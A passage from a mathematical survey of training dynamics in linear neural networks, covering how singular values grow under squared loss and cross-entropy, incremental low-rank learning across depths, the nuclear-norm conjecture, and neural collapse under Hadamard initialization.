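d/dt [½ arsinh(2σ/|C|)] = −∂L/∂σ.

The function arsinh, the inverse hyperbolic sine, is close to a straight line near zero and to a logarithm far from it. So σ itself doesn't follow the plain gradient, but a transformed version of it does. This makes the flow a *mirror flow*. The transformed variable is the slope of a potential,

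Φ(σ) = ½σ arsinh(2σ/|C|) − ¼√(C² + 4σ²).

A mirror flow that starts at zero and fits a set of linear constraints exactly ends at the solution with the smallest total potential. For singular values much smaller than |C|, the potential grows like σ²/(2|C|), an ℓ² penalty that favours spreading strength over many modes. As |C| goes to zero, the potential approaches a multiple of σ, an ℓ¹ penalty that favours a few large modes. Kunin and colleagues derive this mirror flow for wide two-layer networks in which all hidden units share the same imbalance.

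The 2×2 completion problem from earlier shows how the two penalties differ. An ℓ¹ penalty favors the rank-one completion, which has the smaller sum of singular values (2 versus 2.24). An ℓ² penalty favors the completion with a zero in the missing entry, which has the smaller sum of squares (3 versus 4). This only illustrates what each penalty favors, because the singular vectors rotate in such a problem and the mirror flow on singular values doesn't determine how they rotate.

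In ordinary regression, the effect can disappear from the end-to-end matrix. In *On the spectral bias of two-layer linear networks*, Varre, Vladarean and colleagues start the second layer at zero and the first at √(2γ) times a matrix with perpendicular rows of length one, so that C = 2γ. They prove that for every γ > 0 the network converges to the same end-to-end matrix, the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared entries. In this problem, that matrix also has the smallest sum of singular values of any exact fit.

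What γ changes is the hidden layer. If the final end-to-end matrix has singular values σᵢ, the first layer ends with

√(γ + √(σᵢ² + γ²))

in those modes and √(2γ) in all other directions. For end-to-end values of 4 and 1, a start with γ = 5 gives 3.38 and 3.18, with 3.16 everywhere else, so the layer has nearly equal singular values. With γ = 0.0001 it has 2.00 and 1.00, with 0.014 elsewhere, and is nearly rank two.

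Varre and colleagues checked this on five random training examples with ten inputs and three outputs, using 200 hidden units. With γ = 0.0001, only three singular values of the first layer stood out, while with γ = 1 the layer kept rank ten. They also trained a network of 20 ReLU units on data generated by a network with two ReLU units. Its first layer became approximately rank two when the starting weights were small, but stayed high-rank when they were larger. This suggests the pattern extends beyond linear models, although the proof covers only linear ones.

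Training is slow when γ is small. With whitened inputs, mode i rises at a time of about ln(1/γ)/(2sᵢ), so as γ shrinks, the modes are again learned in stages, as in the balanced model. All the modes start at exactly zero, but the small imbalance is enough to make them grow.

### Wide random networks and the mixed regime

The usual practice is to draw all starting weights independently at random. Let κ be the variance of one weight times the width of the hidden layer. Tu, Aranguri and Jacot (2024), in *Mixed Dynamics In Linear Networks*, prove that if the hidden layer is much wider than the inputs and outputs, each singular value of the end-to-end matrix approximately follows

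dσ/dt = −2√(σ² + κ²) uᵀ∇L(W)v.

This is the unbalanced equation with C = 2κ for every mode. The network's layers start at equal size, but it behaves as if they were unequal because of the directions of the weights. For a given mode, the hidden vectors W₁v and W₂ᵀu have about the same length, but in a wide random network they are almost perpendicular, so their dot product is much smaller than the product of their lengths. Tu and colleagues find that the cosine of the angle between them is about σ/√(σ² + κ²).

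A mode is therefore lazy while σ is well below κ and behaves like a balanced mode when σ is well above it. Different modes can be in different regimes at once, which Tu and colleagues call *mixed* dynamics. In the table above, C = 0.1 gives κ = 0.05. The strong mode crosses this threshold first and speeds up while the weak mode is still lazy.

The threshold matters when the target contains noise. Tu and colleagues study a low-rank d × d matrix whose nonzero singular values are proportional to d, observed with noise whose largest singular value grows more slowly, for instance like √d. If κ grows faster than d, all modes stay lazy and the network learns signal and noise at the same relative rate, so its distance from the true matrix stays substantial throughout training. If κ grows more slowly than d, the signal modes cross the threshold and converge before the network has learned much of the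 noise, so stopping at the right time recovers the true matrix.

In one of Tu and colleagues' runs with a rank-five target, the five largest singular values accelerated as they crossed the threshold. The error was lowest during a short period after those five had converged and before the others caught up. A smaller κ improves the separation but lengthens training. They also calculate that fully lazy training on this problem requires a width of more than about d², unless the variance of the starting matrix's entries grows with d. They suggest this could be why lazy training is rare in practice.

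### Alignment before the loss falls

Small random starts are not aligned either, yet the aligned S-curves describe them fairly well. The reason is a short first phase in which the relevant directions line up while the loss barely moves. As long as all products of weights are tiny, the interaction terms between modes are negligible, and the hidden vectors a = W₁v and b = W₂ᵀu of each target mode obey

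da/dt = sb, db/dt = sa.

The sum of the two vectors grows like e^(st) and their difference shrinks like e^(−st), so both vectors turn towards their sum. If they start perpendicular and equally long, the cosine of the angle between them is tanh(2st).

In the running example with starting vectors of length 0.001, the cosine for the strong mode is already 0.96 at t = 0.25, but the mode's strength is only about 0.000004 and the loss is still 8.5. The mode gets halfway to its target at about t = 2.0. Alignment time does not depend on the size of the starting vectors, but visible growth takes longer when they are smaller, which leaves more time for alignment.

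Different target modes must also stop interfering with each other. In the linear phase, the connection between modes i and j grows like e^((sᵢ + sⱼ)t), more slowly than the stronger mode's own strength, so the strongest mode soon dominates the end-to-end matrix. A wide hidden layer helps because random directions in it are nearly perpendicular from the start. Braun and colleagues use their exact solution to follow the remaining connections, which can rise to a peak before they decay to zero. When the weights start small, this decoupling is fast compared with learning, and they conclude that it justifies using aligned formulas for such starts. The argument requires growth rates to depend on signal strength, and Muon's flattened updates remove that dependence.

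### Plateaus fade as the rank of the target rises

Alignment and growth produce a clear plateau in the loss only when few modes are involved. In simulations with 100-dimensional vectors, each target was a sum of random rank-one matrices, and the product trained to fit it had as many components as the target. For a rank-one target, the loss first falls exponentially as the random starting matrix decays, then stays flat while the correct component is too small to matter, and finally drops along an S-curve. A rank-10 target shows the same stages with a longer plateau. At rank 100, the full rank, there is no plateau, and the initial exponential fall leads directly into a slow decline that resembles a power law.

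One explanation is that more random starting vectors cover more of the target's directions. At full rank they span the whole space, so every component receives a useful gradient from the start. The mode equations suggest a second cause. A random full-rank target has many different signal strengths, some close to zero. Each mode may still follow its own S-curve, but the rises overlap, and the weakest modes take so long that the total loss has a long tail instead of a final drop. The loss curve can therefore be smooth even if the model learns the modes one after another.

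## Squared loss with three or more layers

When layers are balanced and aligned, each has the same strength a in a given mode, so a network with L layers has end-to-end strength σ = a^L. With whitened inputs, each layer moves in proportion to the error s − σ and to the strengths of the other L − 1 layers:

da/dt = a^(L−1)(s − a^L).

The product σ = a^L changes La^(L−1) times as fast as a, so

dσ/dt = Lσ^(2−2/L)(s − σ).

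One layer gives the single-matrix equation, and two layers give the logistic equation. Adding more layers slows small modes and speeds up large ones by changing the factor that multiplies the error. For a mode of strength 0.01, this factor is 0.02 with two layers, 0.0065 with three and 0.004 with four. For a mode of strength 4, it is 8 with two layers, 19 with three and 32 with four.

Arora and colleagues prove a version that needs neither alignment nor squared loss. Write ℓ for the loss, since L now counts layers. If the layers start balanced and ℓ is analytic (equal to its Taylor series near every point), then

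dσ/dt = −Lσ^(2−2/L) uᵀ∇ℓ(W)v.

The proof starts from the time derivative of the end-to-end matrix W, which is a sum of L terms, one per layer. The j-th term multiplies the gradient by (WWᵀ)^((j−1)/L) on the left and by (WᵀW)^((L−j)/L) on the right. Multiplying the term by the singular vectors uᵀ on the left and v on the right reduces these two matrices to the scalars σ^(2(j−1)/L) and σ^(2(L−j)/L), whose product is σ^(2−2/L) for every j. The theorem gives the rate of change of each singular value but not its full trajectory, because the singular vectors can rotate and the gradient component of one mode can depend on all the others.

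### How long each mode waits

Early in training s − σ is close to s. With three layers, the aligned equation is then dσ/dt ≈ 3sσ^(4/3), which means that

d/dt σ^(−1/3) = −s.

So σ^(−1/3) falls linearly at a rate equal to the signal strength. In the running example it starts at 4.64. For the strong mode it falls at rate 4 and would reach zero, where σ is infinite, at t = 1.16. In fact the strong mode levels off as it nears its target, and its σ is 3.64 at that time. The weak mode's σ^(−1/3) has by then fallen only to 3.48, so its σ is about 0.024.

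*Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues, 2021) solves the equation for every depth, but for three or more layers the solution gives time as a function of strength rather than strength as a function of time. The exact values for the running example follow.

| Layers | Strong mode halfway | Weak mode halfway | Weak mode's strength when the strong mode is halfway |
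|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.30 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 1.03 | 3.77 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 4.68 | 0.017 |
| Infinitely many (time multiplied by L) | 25.2 | 102.6 | 0.013 |

Adding the second layer makes the largest change. Adding a third roughly halves the weak mode's strength at the point where the strong mode is halfway to its final value, and each further layer lowers it by less.

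The last row uses the limit in *The Implicit Bias of Depth*. As L grows, the exponent 2 − 2/L approaches 2. If one also absorbs the factor L into the unit of time, the equation becomes

dσ/dt = σ²(s − σ),

and early in training 1/σ falls in a straight line at rate s. This limit keeps the end-to-end start fixed at 0.01, so the individual layers do not start small. In a network of 100 layers, each would start at about 0.955.

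If the layers themselves start small, depth makes the wait very long. For three or more layers, the early solution has σ^(−(1−2/L)) falling at rate (L − 2)s, so a mode takes off at about

t = 1 / ((L − 2) s a₀^(L−2)),

where a₀ is the starting strength of each layer. For layers that start at 0.1 and a signal of 1, this is 10 with three layers, 50 with four and more than 10 million with ten. The two-layer delay grows only with the logarithm of the starting strength. If the end-to-end start is one millionth, the running example's modes get halfway at 1.90 and 6.91 with two layers, but at about 25 and 100 with three.

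### How small the start must be

The wait is longer with three or more layers, but the modes separate at much larger starting values than with two. With two layers, both modes grow exponentially at first, and the weak one may reach many times its starting value by the time the strong one rises sharply. With three or more layers and a small start, the weak mode has grown by then only by a factor of (r/(r − 1))^(L/(L−2)), where r is the ratio of the strong signal to the weak one. For r = 4 and L = 3, this factor is 2.37, however small the start.

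*The Implicit Bias of Depth* proves a theorem about this. It calls learning incremental if, at some moment, the stronger mode has reached at least three quarters of its target while the weaker one has reached at most a quarter of its own. As the two signals become more similar and r approaches 1, the largest common starting value that allows incremental learning shrinks exponentially in 1/(r − 1) with two layers. With three or more layers, it shrinks only as a power of r − 1, which is the third power for three layers, the second for four, and the first in the infinitely deep limit. A similar exponential condition holds for two-layer gradient descent with finite steps.

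When signals have similar strengths, two-layer networks must start much closer to zero than deeper ones to learn the modes one after the other. For strengths of 1 and 0.9, the exact solutions give the largest end-to-end starting value at which the first mode reaches 90 percent of its target before the second reaches 10 percent. This value is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹ for two layers, 0.0001 for three, 0.0007 for four and 0.007 in the infinitely deep limit.

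### Effective rank over time

Chou and colleagues track the effective rank of the whole matrix, which is the sum of its singular values divided by the largest one. It is 1 for a rank-one matrix and never exceeds the ordinary rank. In the running example, it starts at 2 because the two modes are equal, dips to about 1.02 with two layers and 1.006 with three, and ends at 5/4 = 1.25.

With more modes, the effective rank first drops to the number of modes that share the largest signal and then climbs in steps. In one experiment, Chou and colleagues trained a two-layer product to match a 200 by 200 symmetric matrix of rank three with eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1. The effective rank fell to 1, then plateaued at 1, 1.5 and 1.6, which are the effective ranks of the target's best approximations of rank one, two and three. They predict when each plateau begins and ends, for the two-layer flow and for gradient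 descent at any depth, if the gaps between eigenvalues are large enough. The plateaus also appeared when they added random noise whose largest singular value was 5 percent of the target's.

Chou and colleagues point out that a long enough run also fits the noise, so the plateaus help remove noise only if training stops at the one that corresponds to the clean matrix.

The analysis assumes that all layers start at the same multiple of the identity. As with two balanced layers, no mode can then cross zero, so the network never learns the target's negative eigenvalues. Starting one layer slightly lower than the others lets modes cross zero, and rounding errors alone can sometimes do the same.

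The earlier formulas could put the end of a plateau before its beginning, and it was hard to tell when this would happen. For two layers, Wang and Chou (2026), in *Stability of Low-Rank Implicit Regularization in Perturbed Deep Matrix Factorization*, derive explicit conditions on the eigenvalue gaps, the initialization and the learning rate that rule this out. They also prove that the low-rank phase persists under a small change to the target, and bound how far its endpoints move.

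### From slower modes to low-rank solutions

The gaps between modes can affect the final matrix when the data leave it undetermined. An extreme case has a single measurement. Suppose the only information about W is that its inner product with M, the sum of the products of matching entries, is 17. M itself satisfies this, and so do infinitely many other matrices. From the aligned start of the running example, the modes obey

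dσᵢ/dt = Lσᵢ^(2−2/L) sᵢ(17 − 4σ₁ − σ₂).

Both modes now share one error, and both stop changing when it reaches zero. A single matrix ends very close to M, with singular values of 4.00 and 1.01. Two layers end at 4.24 and 0.045, and three at 4.24 and 0.021. The weak mode has no target of its own, and it stays small because the strong mode fits the measurement before the weak one has grown much.

Arora and colleagues use this kind of problem to show how depth changes the relation between modes. With a single matrix, the weak mode grows a quarter as much as the strong mode. With two layers, it grows like the fourth root of the strong mode, so a larger measured number would still increase it. With three layers, the weak mode's σ^(−1/3) falls a quarter as far as the strong mode's and cannot drop below 3.48, so the weak mode stays below 0.024 no matter how large the measured number is.

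Matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a matrix, is harder to analyze because the singular vectors rotate. The gradient contains only the errors on the observed entries. The mode that best reduces those errors grows first, and the remaining errors determine which grows next. If a few modes can fit all the observed entries, the gradient vanishes while the other modes are still near zero, so the final matrix is nearly low-rank.

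### Experiments on matrix completion

Arora and colleagues tested this on random 100 by 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10. Every layer was 100 units wide, so the layer widths did not limit the rank. The starting weights were random with a standard deviation of 0.001, and the learning rate was also 0.001. Networks with two, three and four layers all recovered the matrix well when trained on many entries. With few entries, three and four layers had much lower errors than two, but four did no better than three.

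They also tracked the singular values while training on 2,000 entries of a rank-5 matrix and on 10,000 film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, arranged in a 943 by 1,682 matrix. The film ratings are a useful test because they were not constructed to have low rank. In both cases, the singular values of deeper products moved more slowly when small and faster when large, and the final matrices had lower effective rank. The singular vectors of the two-layer product lined up with those of the gradient while the singular values were moving.

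A 20 by 20 matrix of rank 2 has 400 entries but only 76 degrees of freedom, so it could be recovered from far fewer than 400 random measurements. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026) report a later experiment in *Compressive Sensing* in which networks with three and four layers recovered such a matrix from close to 76 measurements. Networks with two layers needed considerably more, though still fewer than 400.

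Two layers may do worse partly because of the size of the starting weights. When Arora and colleagues reduced these weights, the two-layer results moved further towards low rank, while the three-layer results did not change noticeably. They suggest that two layers might eventually match three, but only with starting weights far smaller than usual. The theorem in *The Implicit Bias of Depth* gives a reason to expect this.

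### Does training minimize the nuclear norm?

A matrix's nuclear norm is the sum of its singular values. Minimizing it is a standard way to look for low-rank solutions. Among matrices that fit the data, the one with the smallest nuclear norm also has the lowest rank under suitable conditions. In 2017, Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient flow on a product of two factors automatically finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm as the initialization shrinks to zero. Their conjecture concerned positive semidefinite matrices, which are symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues.

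They proved it for measurement matrices that commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter. The singular vectors then stay fixed, and the problem reduces to one equation per mode. Arora and colleagues extended the proof to any depth. This was puzzling because their experiments showed that depth changes the solution. The result also ruled out a natural alternative, that deeper networks minimize the sum of the singular values raised to some power between 0 and 1, such as the square root. In one of their commuting problems, gradient flow ends with two singular values of 1, even though 1 + ε and 1 − ε would fit equally well and make every such sum smaller.

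Commuting measurements are a narrow case because at most d of them can be linearly independent in d dimensions, while recovering even a rank-one matrix requires about 2d measurements. Arora and colleagues therefore compared trained networks directly with the nuclear-norm minimizer. With many observed entries, the two agreed. With few, networks of both two and three layers ended with a larger nuclear norm and a lower effective rank than the minimizer. The cases with few entries can distinguish the two explanations, because with plentiful data the matrix with the lowest rank is also the one with the smallest nuclear norm.

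Razin and Cohen gave a more drastic counterexample in 2020. Suppose the data fix every entry except x in a 2×2 matrix with rows (x, 1) and (1, 0). The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0, where it equals 2, and the determinant is −1 for every x. In their later lecture notes, Cohen and Razin show that a singular value of a balanced product can never cross zero, so the determinant of the end-to-end matrix keeps its initial sign. If that sign is positive, the loss can approach zero only if x becomes very large. For example, x must be at least 98 once the three known entries are within 0.01 of their values. As the loss goes to zero, the second singular value goes to zero and every norm of the matrix goes to infinity, so the flow moves towards rank one without minimizing any norm.

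This example does not strictly contradict a claim about where the flow converges, because the flow does not converge. Changing the 0 in the corner to 0.1 removes that objection. The smallest nuclear norm is again 2, now at x = 0.1, where the determinant is −0.99. A run with a positive determinant cannot end there, and if it fits the data, it must end with x at 10 or more. At x = 10, the matrix has rank one and a nuclear norm of 10.1. But even this example does not contradict the conjecture in its original form, since x = 10 gives the smallest nuclear norm among positive semidefinite completions.

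In 2021, Li, Luo and Lyu challenged the original form of the conjecture with an account they called greedy low-rank learning. The procedure starts at zero. At each stage, it adds the direction along which the loss falls fastest, then trains at the new rank until the loss stops falling. It passes through the same sequence of ranks as the saddle-to-saddle picture of Jacot and colleagues. Li, Luo and Lyu argued that, under certain assumptions, gradient flow in two-layer networks follows this procedure when the initial weights are vanishingly small, and they used the procedure to construct counterexamples to the conjecture. They also extended the account to deeper networks, where the initial weights need not be nearly as small.

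In the norm explanation, a norm fixes the ranking of all solutions before training, whatever path training takes, whereas in the greedy explanation the solution is wherever the path first fits the data. The greedy process favours low rank but doesn't guarantee the lowest possible rank, because an early choice of direction may turn out badly. Arora and colleagues had already noted that, for three or more layers, no penalty added to the loss can make gradient descent on a single matrix reproduce exactly how the product of the layers moves.

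### What recent work has settled

The general nuclear-norm conjecture has been settled. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as false in full generality, since gradient flow may find a solution of even lower rank than the nuclear-norm minimizer. The 2025 survey by Wendin and Altafini likewise describes training from near zero as tending towards greedy low-rank models.

Proofs that training recovers a low-rank matrix are available mainly for two layers. The 2026 survey by Chou and colleagues describes results showing that gradient descent comes close to the true matrix after a certain number of steps, if the random starting values are small and the measurements nearly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. For random Gaussian measurements of a d × d matrix of rank r, the proof requires a number of measurements proportional to κ⁶r²d, where κ is the ratio of the largest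 to the smallest nonzero singular value. Such a matrix has only r(2d − r) degrees of freedom, and it is unclear whether the dependence on κ and the extra factor of r are necessary or come from the method of proof.

The same survey lists the extension to three or more layers as open, although the most impressive experimental results are at these depths. One idea uses the geometry that a product of layers imposes on the space of matrices, in which distances depend on the singular values. Numerical experiments in the infinitely deep limit suggest that the flow tends toward solutions surrounded by the most volume in this geometry, but there is no clear explanation yet.

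## Cross-entropy with two layers draws the singular values to equality

Under squared loss, each mode has a finite target. Cross-entropy provides none. For an example of class c with logits z₁, …, z_K, the loss is

ln(1 + Σ_{k≠c} e^{−(z_c − z_k)}).

The differences z_c − z_k are the example's margins. With four classes and all three margins at 2, the loss is 0.34. Doubling the logits lowers it to 0.05, and no finite logits bring it to zero. A classifier that gets every training example right can therefore always lower its loss by scaling up its logits, and the singular values of its logit matrix grow without limit. It remains to find the matrix's direction, that is, how the ratios between its singular values change.

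### Unconstrained features and neural collapse

A deep classifier turns each input into a feature vector and multiplies it by a final weight matrix to get logits. The unconstrained features model leaves out everything before the features and trains the features directly, on the grounds that a large network can give its training inputs almost any features. With K classes, n examples per class and d features, the logit matrix is Z = WH, where W is K × d and H is d × nK. This is a two-layer linear network whose inputs are perpendicular unit vectors, one per example. Its gradient flow is

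dW/dt = (Y − P)Hᵀ, dH/dt = Wᵀ(Y − P).

Each column of Y has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere, and P contains the softmax probabilities.

Trained classifiers often approach a symmetric state called neural collapse. All examples of a class share one feature vector, the class vectors are equally long and separated by equal angles, and each class's classifier weights point in the same direction as its class vector. With four classes, the vectors point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, about 109.5° apart. In this model, neural collapse is the state in which the logit matrix for K classes has K − 1 equal nonzero singular values.

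*An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) showed that once the loss falls below ln 2, the flow can converge only to directions that satisfy the first-order conditions for minimizing the weight norm while keeping every margin at least 1. Neural collapse is the global minimum of that problem, but saddle points also satisfy the conditions, so the theorem doesn't rule out converging to one. *Diagonalizing the Softmax* rules this out for a special initialization by following the flow's whole path.

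### A start that keeps the singular vectors fixed

The difficulty is the softmax, which acts on individual entries and generally turns the singular vectors. Hadamard initialization avoids this. A Sylvester Hadamard matrix has entries ±1 and perpendicular rows, and its size is a power of two. For K = 4 the rows are

(1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1), (1, −1, −1, 1).

The Hadamard rows, divided by √K, are the singular vectors of the logits Z. With one example per class, every column of Z contains the same four numbers in a different order. Exponentiating the entries preserves this pattern, and so does dividing by the column sums, which are all equal. Every matrix with this pattern has the Hadamard rows as singular vectors, so Z, P and Y share them and only the singular values change. With several examples per class, the columns repeat.

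The first row adds the same constant to all of an example's logits, which does not affect the softmax, so its singular value never changes and we can set it to zero. Each of the other K − 1 modes splits the classes into two equal halves. Let aᵢ be the singular value of mode i divided by K√n, and measure time in units that absorb a factor of 2√n. If the layers are balanced, the flow becomes

daᵢ/dt = aᵢbᵢ/D,

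where

- mⱼ = Σᵢ Ψᵢⱼaᵢ is the margin of the correct class over the j-th wrong class,
- Ψᵢⱼ is 2 if mode i puts those two classes in different halves, and 0 otherwise,
- bᵢ = Σⱼ Ψᵢⱼe^{−mⱼ},
- D = 1 + Σⱼ e^{−mⱼ}.

The probability of the j-th wrong class is e^{−mⱼ}/D. A mode's relative growth rate, bᵢ/D, is therefore twice the total probability of the wrong classes that the mode separates from the correct one. For four classes, the system is

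da₁/dt = 2a₁(e^{−2(a₁+a₃)} + e^{−2(a₁+a₂)})/D

da₂/dt = 2a₂(e^{−2(a₂+a₃)} + e^{−2(a₁+a₂)})/D

da₃/dt = 2a₃(e^{−2(a₁+a₃)} + e^{−2(a₂+a₃)})/D

D = 1 + e^{−2(a₁+a₂)} + e^{−2(a₁+a₃)} + e^{−2(a₂+a₃)}.

Unlike the aligned modes under squared loss, these modes affect each other. Subtracting the relative growth rates of the first two gives

d/dt ln(a₁/a₂) = 2(e^{−2(a₁+a₃)} − e^{−2(a₂+a₃)})/D,

which is negative whenever a₁ is larger than a₂. With four classes, the ratio of any two unequal modes therefore moves towards one at every moment. A strong mode has already removed most of the confusion between the classes it separates, which leaves it less to gain from further growth.

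The table follows a run that starts with one mode at 0.03 and two at 0.01.

| Time | Strong mode | Each weak mode | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 3 |
| 5.1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.70 |
| 10.5 | 1.34 | 1.00 | 1.34 |
| about 140 | 2.21 | 2.00 | 1.11 |
| about 160,000 | 4.05 | 4.00 | 1.01 |

### Proof of equalization

With eight or more classes, the ratio of two modes can move away from one for a while, so the proof needs a measure that covers all modes together. Let A be the sum of the aᵢ, and let âᵢ = aᵢ/A be each mode's share. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the uniform vector to these shares is

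KL = −ln(K − 1) − (1/(K − 1)) Σᵢ ln âᵢ.

It is zero when all modes are equal and positive otherwise, and it goes to infinity if any share goes to zero. Since ln aᵢ grows at rate bᵢ/D and ln A at rate Σaᵢbᵢ/(AD),

dKL/dt = (1/D) [Σaᵢbᵢ/A − Σbᵢ/(K − 1)].

Three identities turn this into a statement about margins. Exchanging the order of summation gives Σaᵢbᵢ = Σmⱼe^{−mⱼ}. Exactly K/2 modes contribute to each margin, each with a factor of 2, so Σbᵢ = KΣe^{−mⱼ}. Each mode likewise contributes to K/2 margins, so Σmⱼ = KA. Substituting,

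dKL/dt = (1/(AD)) [Σmⱼe^{−mⱼ} − (Σmⱼ)(Σe^{−mⱼ})/(K − 1)].

Chebyshev's sum inequality bounds the sum of the products of two sequences in opposite order, where one is large when the other is small. The sum is at most the product of the sequences' sums divided by the number of terms. The K − 1 numbers mⱼ and e^{−mⱼ} are in opposite order, so the bracket is never positive. It is zero only when all margins are equal, which requires all modes to be equal because Ψ is invertible.

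*Diagonalizing the Softmax* reaches the same result by writing the bracket as a sum over pairs. Each term is proportional to (mᵢ − mⱼ)(e^{−mᵢ} − e^{−mⱼ}), which is never positive. This is also the usual proof of Chebyshev's sum inequality.

The paper concludes from the steady fall that KL goes to zero. A small step is missing, because a falling quantity can level off early, especially in a system that keeps slowing down. The gap closes if we measure progress by ln A instead of time:

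dKL/d(ln A) = 1 − (average margin)/(weighted average margin),

where the weights are e^{−mⱼ}. Suppose KL levelled off above zero. The shares would then all stay above some positive number, but they would also stay away from equality. As A grows, the weighted average approaches the smallest margin, which would remain below the plain average by at least a fixed percentage. KL would then fall by at least a fixed amount each time A doubled. Since A grows without limit, KL would eventually become negative, which is impossible.

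### Logarithmic growth

Once the modes have a common value a, every margin is Ka, and

da/dt = Ka e^{−Ka} / (1 + (K − 1)e^{−Ka}).

Late in training the denominator is close to one, so e^{Ka} grows at rate K²a. This gives

a ≈ (ln t + ln ln t + ln K)/K.

The common value therefore grows like the logarithm of time. With four classes, training ten times longer adds only about 0.6 to each mode. The loss per example falls roughly like (K − 1)/(K t ln t). Under squared loss, by contrast, the gap between a mode and its target shrinks exponentially once the mode is close.

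Equalization slows down as well. For the broader class of models to which this one belongs, *The Implicit Bias of Depth* cites a convergence rate of only 1/ln t for the direction. Close to equality, the equations above give a more specific answer. Let a be the average of the modes and write each mode as a(1 + εᵢ). To first order,

dεᵢ/da = −εᵢ,

so the relative differences shrink like e^{−a}. Even the absolute differences, aεᵢ, eventually vanish. But reducing the relative differences by a factor of e requires a to grow by 1, which raises all margins by K and takes roughly e^K times as long. This factor is about 55 for four classes, 3,000 for eight and 9 million for sixteen.

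### Eight classes and a long detour

The ordinary squared distance to equality is

M = ½ Σᵢ (âᵢ − 1/(K − 1))².

*Diagonalizing the Softmax* proves that M always falls with four classes but can rise with eight or more. In the paper's main example, which has eight classes, the seven modes start at (1, 1, 1, 1, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001).

This happens because different modes separate different classes. The eight classes form four pairs, and within each pair only the fourth mode and the three tiny ones separate the two classes. Any other two classes differ in at least two of the large modes. At the start, the margin within a pair is therefore about 2, while all other margins are at least 4. Most of the remaining confusion is within the pairs, so the fourth mode grows fastest until it is about twice as large as each of the other large modes, at which point the smallest margins are equal. The shares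 move from about (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0, 0, 0) towards (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0, 0, 0), and M rises from 0.054 towards 0.069. KL falls throughout because it weights the relative growth of the tiny modes heavily enough to more than offset the growing imbalance among the large ones.

Near this lopsided direction, the tiny modes have twice the relative growth rate of the large ones, so they quadruple while the large ones double. Closing a thousandfold gap this way requires the large modes to grow several hundredfold. Because growth is logarithmic in time, the time needed is exponential in the resulting margins.

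In the paper's simulation, M dipped briefly under the ordinary flow and then rose for the rest of the run. The modes were still far from equal at t = 10⁶. To show the end of the process, the simulation also used a normalized flow, which rescales the velocity to length one. Under this flow, M rose and then fell, and the modes became nearly equal after a path length of about 1,000.

Other measures can rise at other numbers of classes. The ratio of the largest mode to the smallest always falls with up to eight classes, but the paper gives an initialization with sixteen classes from which it rises. M is guaranteed to fall only when the modes are close to equal. The paper's sufficient condition is that M is below both 1/(8K²) and 1/(18K³A²), and the second bound becomes stricter as the modes grow.

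### Random starts

Small random weights usually avoid such detours. While the logits are close to zero, every class has probability 1/K, so Y − P is the label matrix with the mean of each column subtracted. For balanced classes, all K − 1 nonzero singular values of this matrix are equal. All the relevant modes therefore grow at the same exponential rate, and the early logit matrix with one example per class is proportional to

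S(XXᵀ/d)S.

Here S is the identity matrix with 1/K subtracted from every entry, and X is a K × d matrix of independent Gaussian numbers. As the width d grows, XXᵀ/d approaches the identity and the logits approach a multiple of S, whose modes are already equal.

In simulations with four classes, width four and starting weights of about 0.001, the loss barely changed for about the first thousand steps while the singular vectors rotated into alignment. The singular values then grew sharply, and their shares drifted towards one third. The Hadamard run with matching starting singular values began growing sharply at about the same time and matched the predictions of the reduced equations exactly. With random weights, KL went up and down during the first stage. This does not contradict the theorem, which covers only fixed singular vectors.

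The Hadamard run predicted the random run less accurately at eight and sixteen classes, whereas this kind of approximation is usually very accurate under squared loss. A hidden layer five or ten times as wide as the number of classes brought the shares close to equality during the first stage. Starting weights of ordinary size shortened that stage by about half but left more of the logit matrix outside the expected singular vectors.

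### What the second layer changes

If training adjusts the logits directly, the factor aᵢ disappears from the equation:

daᵢ/dt = bᵢ/D.

This makes a large difference in the eight-class example. With one layer, the three tiny modes start at a speed of 0.29, compared with 0.24 for the fourth mode and 0.07 for the other large modes. The tiny modes catch up early, and the paper proves that M falls at all times for every power of two. With two layers, the tiny modes start at a speed of only 0.0003.

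With a second layer, training can spend a long time where some modes are close to zero, as it can under squared loss. The one-layer and two-layer models both end with equal modes, and their late growth is logarithmic. With one layer it is a ≈ ln(K²t)/K, without the small ln ln t term that appears with two. The second layer therefore changes the path and how long it takes, but not the final direction. With more than two layers, the final direction changes too.

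### Why equality wins here

With balanced classes, the label matrix gives every mode the same target under squared loss, so two layers trained with that loss would also end with equal modes. Cross-entropy has no such targets, and many unequal solutions also bring the loss to zero. With four classes, for example, one mode can stay at zero while the other two grow, because all the margins, 2a₁, 2a₂ and 2(a₁ + a₂), go to infinity.

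The two-layer flow favours the direction with the largest minimum margin for a given sum of singular values. The average margin is KA/(K − 1) however that sum is divided among the modes, so the minimum is largest when all margins are equal, which requires equal singular values.

On a less symmetric task, the same preference can concentrate the solution in one mode. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (Yun, Krishnan and Mobahi, 2020) studies two-class problems in networks whose modes stay separate, including diagonal networks. It proves that an L-layer network of this kind converges to a stationary point of a margin problem that measures size by the ℓ_{2/L} norm, which for two layers is the sum of absolute values. Suppose the only margin is 4a₁ + a₂. For a fixed sum a₁ + a₂, the margin is largest when a₂ is zero, so the solution uses only the first mode. A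 single layer, which measures size by the sum of squares, would keep a ratio of 4 to 1 between a₁ and a₂.

A fully connected network with a single output has only one mode to learn. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, analysed this case for any depth and any linearly separable data, provided the starting loss is no higher than that of a network with zero output. The last layer is a single row, so it has rank one. Together with the conservation laws, this implies that in every layer the squares of all singular values except the largest sum to at most a constant set by the initialization. The largest singular value grows without limit, so each layer approaches rank one relative to its size, and neighbouring layers align. For the logistic loss (cross-entropy with two classes), they also proved that the end-to-end direction converges to the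 maximum-margin direction for almost all datasets whose closest examples to the decision boundary span the input space.

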